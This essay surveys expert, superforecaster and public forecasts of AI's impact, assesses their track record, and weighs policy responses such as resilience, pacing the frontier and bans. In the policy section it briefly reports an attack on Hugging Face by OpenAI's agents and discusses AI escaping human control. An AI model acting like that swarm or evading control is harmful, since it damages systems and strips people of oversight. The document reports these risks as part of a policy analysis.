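Researchers can measure how AI has already affected exam marks or cancer screening, but people disagree most about effects that haven't happened yet. In surveys from 2025 and 2026, experts most often expected AI to matter about as much as electricity, and a large minority expected it to matter more. Recent forecasters have often underestimated what AI would soon be able to do, while others have expected it to change society sooner than it did.

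### What experts and the public expected in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has surveyed a panel of AI scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers since June 2025. It compares their forecasts with those of the public and of *superforecasters*, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Most superforecasters earned the title by finishing in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament for US intelligence agencies, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

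The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. For one question, experts forecast what level AI would reach by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, which ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, leaving 30% for lower levels. Agriculture is one of Karnofsky's two precedents for transformative AI, so counting levels 9 and 10 together, these experts gave roughly a one-in-three chance that AI will be transformative by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers.

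The table adds results from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average level expected on the scale by 2040 | 8.06 | 7.89 | 7.25 |
| Share expecting AI's effect on the US over 20 years to be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Share expecting AI to make people worse at forming relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |
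| Median chance that an AI-driven event kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 | 62% | 70% | 35% |

The first row covers only people who had answered the same question nine months earlier. Since then, the average had risen by 0.20 among experts, 0.39 among superforecasters and 0.07 among the public. Neither group was simply more optimistic, since the public expected less benefit from AI than experts did but also thought a serious accident or attack much less likely.

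The median expert gave a 2% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress to 2030 is slow, and a 10% chance if it is rapid. Both figures are far below Yudkowsky's 95% estimate for extinction.

Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025), in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, asked 1,026 adults in Sweden, drawn from a random sample, what AI would eventually lead to. Major medical breakthroughs were the only outcome that most of them expected (82.6%). About 41% expected a major rise in unemployment and 40% a major improvement in living standards. When the researchers grouped people by their answers, only 11% fell into a group that doubted most of the benefits and most of the harms. The survey ran between June and October 2024, so it is now old, and only a quarter of the people invited took part.

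### How wording changes the answer

More of the Swedes expected superintelligent machines beyond human control (33.9%) than machines that could do every type of job as well as people (28.4%). Both answers can be consistent, since a machine could outthink everyone and still be worse than people at some jobs, such as plumbing. But a newspaper could use the same survey to report either that a third of Swedes expect superintelligence or that most don't expect even human-level AI.

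The expert panel's median date for AGI, 2050, also depends on a demanding definition. The AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, and cost no more than five times as much as a person. An AI that outperformed nearly every professional except judges would not qualify. The panelists forecast when most of them would *agree* that such AI exists, which could be later than when it arrives.

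The date also assumes that the panel would agree on this before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. On that assumption, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the panel would agree by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. Together, these answers imply that the overall chance reaches 50% only in about 2057. They also imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so they don't support the claim that experts have ruled out early AGI.

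*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a similar median of 2040 to 2050 for "high-level machine intelligence", which required only that AI could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The forecast date has barely moved since then, even though the standard is now much higher.

AI Impacts, a research group in California, ran its latest large survey in October 2023, with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals. They gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar 2022 survey. But they gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable only by 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that were better than people at every task would seem able to do any occupation.

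In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report drafted mainly by language models, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain the difference by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, not when employers would automate them. The surveyed researchers may have pictured something easier when they read "task" than when they read "occupation". Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in another way can move the forecast date by 10 to 15 years.

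The expert panel's first report also had a wording problem. It stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. titotal pointed out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the survey had asked what percentage of the panel would, in 2030, choose "rapid" as the best description of progress. Suppose someone gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Their answer to the survey's question should then be 26%, not 20%. The institute corrected the text, but nobody knows which question each expert had in mind.

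Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected to the scenarios. Even in the "slow" one, robots in some homes can make coffee and load a dishwasher by the end of 2030. Anyone who expected less progress had no suitable option, and the choices may have led others to see that much as the minimum.

### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) used similar scenarios in a survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026. On average, the 69 economists in the final sample gave slow progress by 2030 a probability of 38.6%, moderate progress 47.4% and rapid progress 14.0%. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do.

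| Median forecast of yearly US growth | 2025–2029 | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No group's median is near 30%. The economists' most surprising answer is the 3.5%, because it is their forecast for an economy 15 to 20 years after machines have surpassed people at most work. In their written reasons, they cite slow adoption, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. But in the growth models, growth stays slow for that long only if adoption is very slow or bottlenecks are severe.

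Karger and colleagues suggest that some people may have kept their forecasts too close to the historical growth figures shown next to the questions. The economists were also far less certain about the rapid scenario. The median economist's range for growth in the late 2040s was 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance of higher growth.

### The record on what AI can do

Hadshar describes a four-month tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022 for 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. One question was whether, by 2025, an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Superforecasters put the chance at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025.

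An event with a 2.3% chance happens about once in 43 times, so one miss proves little. The institute later checked four AI questions from the tournament, including this one, and found that superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. All four misses could have happened because AI progressed faster than either group expected, so they are weaker evidence than four unrelated misses. They still show that a good record on world politics doesn't guarantee good forecasts about AI.

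Newer forecasts have had the same problem. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. In the spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes. (Naam's reading of four hours would already exceed the forecast.)

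The experts' forecast for 2026 implies that task length doubles about every seven months, close to METR's long-run trend but much slower than its recent one. After that, they expected growth to slow, with eight-hour tasks only by 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes about one and a quarter doublings, which works out to one doubling in almost three years. Superforecasters expected eight-hour tasks by 2028.

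METR (2025) reported a survey on whether AI research would cause a threefold acceleration in AI progress by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR also estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. This estimate isn't directly comparable, because it covers one company and uses a different measure, but it gives anyone who said 8% in 2025 reason to raise the figure.

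#### Kokotajlo's scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project credits it with predicting models that reason step by step, training runs costing $100 million and sweeping controls on chip exports. Some of its capability forecasts were too slow. It predicted that AI would match expert players of the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at a strong human level in 2022. Its largest errors were about society. Kokotajlo expected AI propaganda and censorship to divide the Western internet into left-wing and right-wing zones, which hasn't happened.

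AI progress has so far been slower than *AI 2027* predicted. When its authors compared their predictions for 2025 with events, they found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a later check gave about 75%. If the whole scenario ran at 65% of its predicted pace from its publication in April 2025, superintelligence would arrive in mid-2029 instead of by the end of 2027. At 75%, it would arrive in late 2028. The authors graded their own predictions, but the result was unfavorable to them. The comparison also provides little evidence about the scenario's most disputed prediction, a sudden acceleration in 2027.

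#### Predictions that progress would stop

Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. In January 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that there were things no model could learn from text alone, such as that objects on a table move when you push it. He said even "GPT-5000" would not know this. Models answered such questions correctly within about a year.

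Marcus also complained that language models invent facts and fail unpredictably. This criticism has held up much better, and the weak gains in consistency that Rabanser and colleagues found support it.

Forecasters have sometimes overestimated AI. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that within twenty years machines could do any work a man can do. Most of the underestimates date from the years since language models began to improve quickly, so they may be a poor guide if the methods change or investment falls sharply.

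### The record on what AI does to society

In April 2019, Elon Musk said Tesla would have over a million driverless taxis on the road the following year. Tesla began carrying paying passengers in June 2025, using a few cars in one city, each with an employee on board. Another company, Waymo, runs a driverless service in several American cities, so the technology did arrive, but years later and on a much smaller scale than Musk predicted. The forecast failed partly because it overestimated what the technology could do. Cars that handled ordinary traffic took many more years to cope with rare situations.

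Predictions of mass unemployment have a longer history of failure. In 1964, a group including the chemist Linus Pauling warned President Johnson that automation was breaking the link between jobs and income, but American employment rose by about a quarter over the next ten years. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed in a similar way, although he was right that AI would become very good at reading scans.

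In 2025, Dario Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years, a forecast that can't be checked until 2030. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid.

Capability forecasts may have done better than forecasts of social effects because a few companies largely determine capability, and they have increased spending on it fairly steadily. Social effects depend on millions of customers, managers, judges and voters, whose behaviour doesn't change as steadily. People have also underestimated some social effects. Few predicted that ChatGPT would have 700 million weekly users within three years or that so many people would form relationships with chatbots.

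Some writers, such as Bender and Hanna or Narayanan and Kapoor, make few dated predictions, so they have no score. A forecaster who avoids dates will look better than Kokotajlo without predicting anything more accurately. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of checkable forecasts as one of the field's main weaknesses.

### The argument from base rates

A *base rate* is how often something has happened in similar cases. Supporters of the normal view can argue as follows:

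1. People have predicted many times that a new technology would soon transform human life.
2. Nearly all of those predictions failed, or came true decades late.
3. The prediction that AI will do so by 2030 is one more of this kind.
4. It therefore needs much stronger evidence than an ordinary forecast.

The usual reply to the third step is that AI belongs to several groups of cases with very different base rates. One group is general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which take decades to transform society. Another is accelerations as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions, of which there have been two in about 10,000 years, or 0.2% per decade.

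The economist Robin Hanson measures history in doublings of the world economy instead of years. It doubled roughly seven times between the start of farming and the start of industry, and has doubled about seven times since 1800. By that measure, another acceleration this century would not be unusual. Two cases are far too few to establish a pattern, but the same objection applies to the 0.2%.

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects a technological singularity in the mid-2040s, accepts that every single technology levels off. But as Fisher and Severini explain, he argues that each one gives way to a steeper successor, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Whether to expect language models to plateau therefore depends on whether they are treated as one technology or as one step in the history of computing, and past data can't settle which grouping is right.

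A base rate is also only a starting point. Suppose someone begins with a 2% chance that AI will transform society by 2035, then sees evidence ten times as likely if transformation is coming as if it isn't. Their estimate should rise to about 17%. Kokotajlo would treat the recent rise in time horizons as evidence of this kind. Narayanan and Kapoor would barely change their estimate, since their view already allows for fast progress in AI. The base-rate argument is a good reason to doubt a confident date, but it can't by itself justify a probability close to zero.

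### Why informed people disagree

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to analyse what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast said about AI between 2018 and 2026. The models broke 1,943 conclusions into their premises, then compared optimists with pessimists to find where their reasoning diverged. A disagreement counted as a "root" if settling another disagreement wouldn't remove it.

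On human extinction, 40% of the roots of disagreement were about causes, such as whether good AI systems could contain a dangerous one. Another 26% were forecasts, and only 11% were about values. On jobs, 48% were forecasts and 38% were about causes. But arguments about AI companions were often about what counts as a real relationship. In one comparison, the neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubted that company from a machine was the same kind of good as human company, though he didn't dispute that chatbots had reduced loneliness for users of Eugenia Kuyda's companion app.

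Two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. The choice of guests is a larger limitation, because one host selected them and he invites many more people who build AI than people who want to refuse it. Including more critics like Watters would probably have produced more disagreement about values and power.

Karger and colleagues divided the variation in their economists' growth forecasts for 2025–2029 into four parts to find the source of the disagreement.

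| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Most of the variation in the economists' forecasts comes from uncertainty rather than disagreement. Their disagreement is almost entirely about what AI of a given ability would do to the economy. Cunningham had concluded instead that forecasters agree about the economics and disagree about how fast AI will improve.

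Despite the 0.3% figure, the economists disagree about AI progress. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. That disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they expect growth to be similar in every scenario. Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who think the most capable AI would multiply growth tenfold.

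Months of discussion don't seem to bring experts who worry about AI much closer to those who don't. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which the two groups worked together to find the source of their disagreement and barely changed their minds. Fisher and Severini report that Hinton thinks temperament explains much of the difference between optimists and pessimists, and that he has attributed his own fears to being "mildly depressed".

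### Incentives and selection

Leaders of AI companies have predicted human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029, much earlier than the expert panel did. These leaders know about unreleased models, but they also raise money from investors who have to believe that AI will earn enormous profits. The investor Marc Andreessen accuses some people who warn about AI of wanting regulation that would keep out competitors, but his own firm makes more money if governments don't regulate.

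Other groups have interests too. AI risk organisations depend on donors who think the danger is close. Critics of AI sell books and talks to people who already distrust technology companies. Economists risk their reputations more by wrongly predicting 30% growth than by wrongly predicting 3%, a forecast many of their colleagues share. None of this shows which forecasts are right, and an employee who joined an AI company because she expected AGI held that belief before the company paid her.

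Selection also affects the surveys. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and ended up with 121, about 2.5%. They adjusted the economists' answers for experience and region, but this can't correct for other differences between the people who replied and those who didn't. Superforecasters qualified mainly by answering questions about politics months or a few years ahead, and "nothing much will change" is often the right answer to those. The habit of predicting little change may have hurt their forecasts about the mathematical olympiad, but it could help with unemployment.

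80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviewed five groups of forecasters and found that all had moved their predicted dates for AGI earlier in recent years, though it judged none especially reliable. Sarma and colleagues treat this kind of agreement between separate methods as stronger evidence than any one forecast. But forecasters see the same new models, read the same METR charts and often read each other, so the five shifts may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five.

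## What each view recommends to governments

Governments have to act on AI, or decide not to, before anyone can know which forecasts are right. According to FAS's *AI Global Risk Framework for Policymakers Briefing Book* (2026), officials' assumptions about where AI is heading, often unstated, affect which risks they deal with first. The normal view supports stronger defences, the transformative view supports slower development, and the counterproductive view supports bans and refusal. Each recommendation also depends on an assumption about what governments can do, which is often the weakest part of the argument.

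### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in *resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm, repair it and adapt. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they made this their main defence against catastrophic risks. They also want governments to regulate dangerous uses of AI as they appear. They cite the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. Automated trading seems to have played a part, and regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast.

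They made a fuller case in May 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to Derek Thompson. Thompson agreed that AI's economic effects had looked normal so far. But he thought that models' unexpected new abilities justified "extraordinary" rules on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan consider an intervention more extraordinary the more of these things it does:

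- It restricts an activity because of harm that people expect, before any has happened.
- It limits the freedom of people who wouldn't cause the harm themselves, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for instance through an emergency declaration.

Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting access mainly because the restrictions would be brittle. Countries can limit the spread of nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to make, but AI doesn't depend on a comparable material. They think rival states can match the leading models within months, and that models anyone can download are only months behind. A government that wanted to keep a dangerous ability out of reach would therefore need increasingly strict measures, which might include licensing every new model, banning companies from publishing models, or stopping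 researchers from moving abroad. A single discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these measures ineffective. The next powerful digital technology would lead to calls for the same restrictions, so the government's new powers would probably become permanent.

They point to encryption as a warning. The American government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. It eventually gave up these restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible.

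Resilience would mean paying people to report software flaws, helping hospitals and power grids find their weaknesses, and screening synthetic biology orders. Most of these measures work whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan add that fuzzers, programs that look for flaws by feeding software unexpected inputs, have been better than humans at this for years. Fuzzers are free to download, and defenders have used them to make software safer.

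But slow adoption by organisations doesn't hold attackers back, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that early internet worms completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a time. If AI does the same, a few months' delay before everyone has a new model could help a hospital that is still fixing its systems.

Resilience also depends on the kind of policymaking that Kapoor and Narayanan say the United States is bad at. Congress has to provide money, and many agencies have to work together. A government that can't do this might get more safety from a crude restriction it can enforce.

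The essay came out two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. In that case, OpenAI's own AI did the damage, so restricting the company would not have punished it for someone else's crime. Resilience also offers little protection against an AI that people can no longer stop, because they may have no chance to recover and adapt.

### Slowing the frontier

The AI Futures Project's preferred policy in *AI 2040* is Plan A, a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence. The deal bans runaway self-improvement by AI, and each country checks that the other complies. They use the extra decade to work on *alignment*, which means getting AI to behave as people intend, and to spread control of the technology widely. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

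In *Introducing Plan A*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander calls the joint regulatory regime with China the plan's linchpin. In the scenario, American officials realise they can't control the situation while the race continues, but analysts tell them China would carry on if America slowed down alone.

Inspectors can count large data centres, but policing ideas would be much harder. In the discussion after the AI Futures Project's announcement, one critic argued that researchers might find an algorithm efficient enough to run superhuman AI on modest hardware. He wanted strict limits on what they could publish. Defenders replied that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another commenter pointed out that if both governments had such an algorithm, each could secretly run it and break the deal.

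Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for much less. He wants companies to keep improving their models, but slowly enough for safety work to keep up. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack showed what a badly behaved swarm of agents can do. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. His plan starts with outside evaluators working inside every leading AI company. Companies in democracies would then agree on common limits, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it well.

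At the end of November, Amodei proposed principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Under the proposal, as described in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, regulators could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to build the next one, except for safety work. Regulators could also stop models that passed certain capability thresholds without comparable improvements in safety, but Amodei doesn't say what the thresholds should be.

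Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days and delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). Both delays are far shorter than the year or two Amodei hopes for. The whole industry would have to work at two thirds of its current pace for abilities that would otherwise arrive in two years to take three. A waiting period also slows a company less than its length suggests, because engineers can keep using the previous model.

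Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the principles but doubts that audits would have enough force. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he also writes that AI companies aren't giving outside evaluators the full access they promised, because they have trade secrets to protect.

#### Objections from Trump, Huang and others

President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. His argument holds only if the winner would stay in control of its AI, which Amodei doubts, and if a slower America would lose. To prevent that loss, Amodei proposes restricting China's access to advanced chips and protecting American models from theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. But these measures make an agreement with China harder. The Chinese newspaper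 Global Times called his proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. The two governments have at least agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, objected to Amodei's approach well before the essay. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and that developing it safely means developing it in the open. Openness lets outsiders find faults that a company has missed or hidden. But a company can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so the argument is weaker for models that would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Nvidia also has a financial interest, because a slowdown could reduce its sales.

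In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that the race is dangerous but objects to letting the winning company set the pace. If every company slows down equally, Anthropic keeps its lead. This is a good argument against voluntary agreements between companies, but it supports passing a law. Amodei himself now says that nobody should rely on large technology companies to regulate themselves.

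### Bans, liability and refusal

People who think AI does more harm than good usually want governments to ban harmful uses, make companies pay for the damage they cause, and protect workers and citizens who refuse AI. Many also object to how politicians choose their advisers. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate, so journalists treat its employees as the experts on danger and ignore outside critics such as Emily Bender.

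Illinois, for example, passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it, and forbids therapists to let AI make treatment decisions. Therapists may still use AI for administrative work. Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

The law protects people from untested treatment, but it restricts therapy chatbots while leaving companion chatbots largely alone, even though therapy chatbots have better evidence behind them. Some people who lose access to a therapy chatbot will get no help. A rule that let companies sell a therapy chatbot once trials had shown it worked, as with medicines, would keep useless ones off the market and leave fewer people without help. The evidence of harm supports restricting particular products much more strongly than banning AI in general.

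Liability works well for harms that a court can trace to one company. It works less well when a product harms millions of people slightly, or when the damage is greater than everything the company owns. Amodei, who heads an AI company, agrees with critics that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have followed every AI regulation.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the strictest ban. Their bill would permanently outlaw AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The bill responds to the fear of superintelligence. It wouldn't stop an employer from using faulty software to reject job applicants, which is the kind of harm that many critics of today's AI care about most.

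### What the two sides agreed to support

The joint statement that leading proponents of the transformative and normal views published in Asterisk in November 2025 also covers policy. Both sides think AI may still be too unreliable in 2029 for work where a mistake would be very serious. They agree on these measures:

- Researchers should work on alignment, and companies should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and limit the damage it could do.
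- Nobody should give today's AI independent control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.
- Developers should have to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should test models during and after training.
- The law should protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Governments should employ people who understand AI well enough to follow its progress.
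- Useful AI should spread through the economy, though nobody should force it into everything.
- Governments should watch for any company that is rapidly improving its AI in secret.

Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls can manage AI's effects even if alignment remains unsolved, while *AI 2027* predicts that those controls would fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. *AI 2027* also says it may eventually make sense to hand some important decisions to AI, once people have rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor instead expect controlling AI to become a growing part of human work.

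People who agree that secrecy is dangerous can still disagree about how much a company must publish. Anthropic cut details from METR's report because it believed they would help competitors. A government could avoid this problem by requiring companies to show such details to regulators, but the public would then have to trust the regulators.

Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, which is sceptical of both hype and doom, similarly concludes that the policy response is much the same whether advanced AI is inherently dangerous or the people building it are just careless. That is true of audits and security rules, but not of a ten-year treaty with China, which would be a drastic response to carelessness.

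### Choosing a policy without knowing which view is right

The following example scores three policies in three possible worlds. In the normal world, AI spreads over decades and people stay in control. In the transformative world, superintelligence could arrive within a few years and escape control. In the counterproductive world, much of what companies sell as AI fails or hurts people. The scores are invented to show how the reasoning works. A positive score means the policy is better than doing nothing.

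| Policy | Normal world | Transformative world | Counterproductive world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare, with audits, government expertise and stronger defences | +2 | +10 | +2 |
| Slow the most advanced AI for ten years | −10 | +50 | +1 |
| Ban AI from medicine, policing, hiring and schools | −8 | 0 | +8 |

Preparing is the only policy that helps whichever of the three views is right. Audits can expose a dangerous model or a product that doesn't work, and secure computers protect a hospital whoever attacks it. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, argue similarly in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that although it is unclear how much automated research will speed up AI, the possible risks are serious enough to justify preparing now.

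The other two policies are harmful or ineffective if the view behind them is wrong. If AI is a normal technology, slowing it delays useful products, including new medicines, and a broad ban would deny patients benefits such as the detection of extra cancers seen in the Swedish screening trial. If AI is transformative, the same ban would achieve almost nothing, because the danger comes from research inside AI companies.

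Whether governments should slow AI as well as prepare for it depends on how likely the transformative world is. The next table shows how likely that world must be for slowing to be worthwhile, assuming the counterproductive world has a 20% chance and the normal world has the rest.

| Assumption about the slowdown | Probability needed |
|---|---|
| The scores above are right | 13% |
| It has only a one-in-five chance of working, but costs the same | 39% |
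| The government can end it after two years if AI turns out to be normal | 3% |
| The restrictions become permanent and cost four times as much | 35% |

The third row assumes that a government can reverse only one of the two mistakes. If it slows AI unnecessarily, it can stop after two years and lose a fifth as much, but if it fails to slow AI in the transformative world, it can't go back. Waiting would be better if the government could take two years to find out which world it was in and still act in time. Relying on this would be dangerous if AI improved as suddenly as it does in *AI 2027*.

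A slowdown may also be hard to reverse. Governments can keep emergency powers for decades, as Kapoor and Narayanan fear, and a country that lost its lead might never regain it. *Radical Optionality* therefore recommends keeping options open while the effects of transformative AI are deeply uncertain. For example, a government might build the ability to inspect data centres now and decide later whether to limit them.

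Narayanan and Kapoor argue that estimates of existential risk are too unreliable to guide policy. The second table partly supports their argument, since an official could justify almost any decision by choosing suitable numbers. But a government that refuses to estimate the risk must still decide whether to pursue a slowdown, and if it decides against one, it is acting as if the risk is too low to justify it.

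Williams argues that even sceptics should give the superintelligence perspective weight in collective decisions. Suppose, for example, that a sceptic gives the transformative world a 10% chance. On the scores above, she should oppose a fixed ten-year slowdown but support one that the government would end after two years if AI turned out to be normal. People who are confident that superintelligence is close could also be wrong, which is a good reason to put an expiry date on any restriction they propose.
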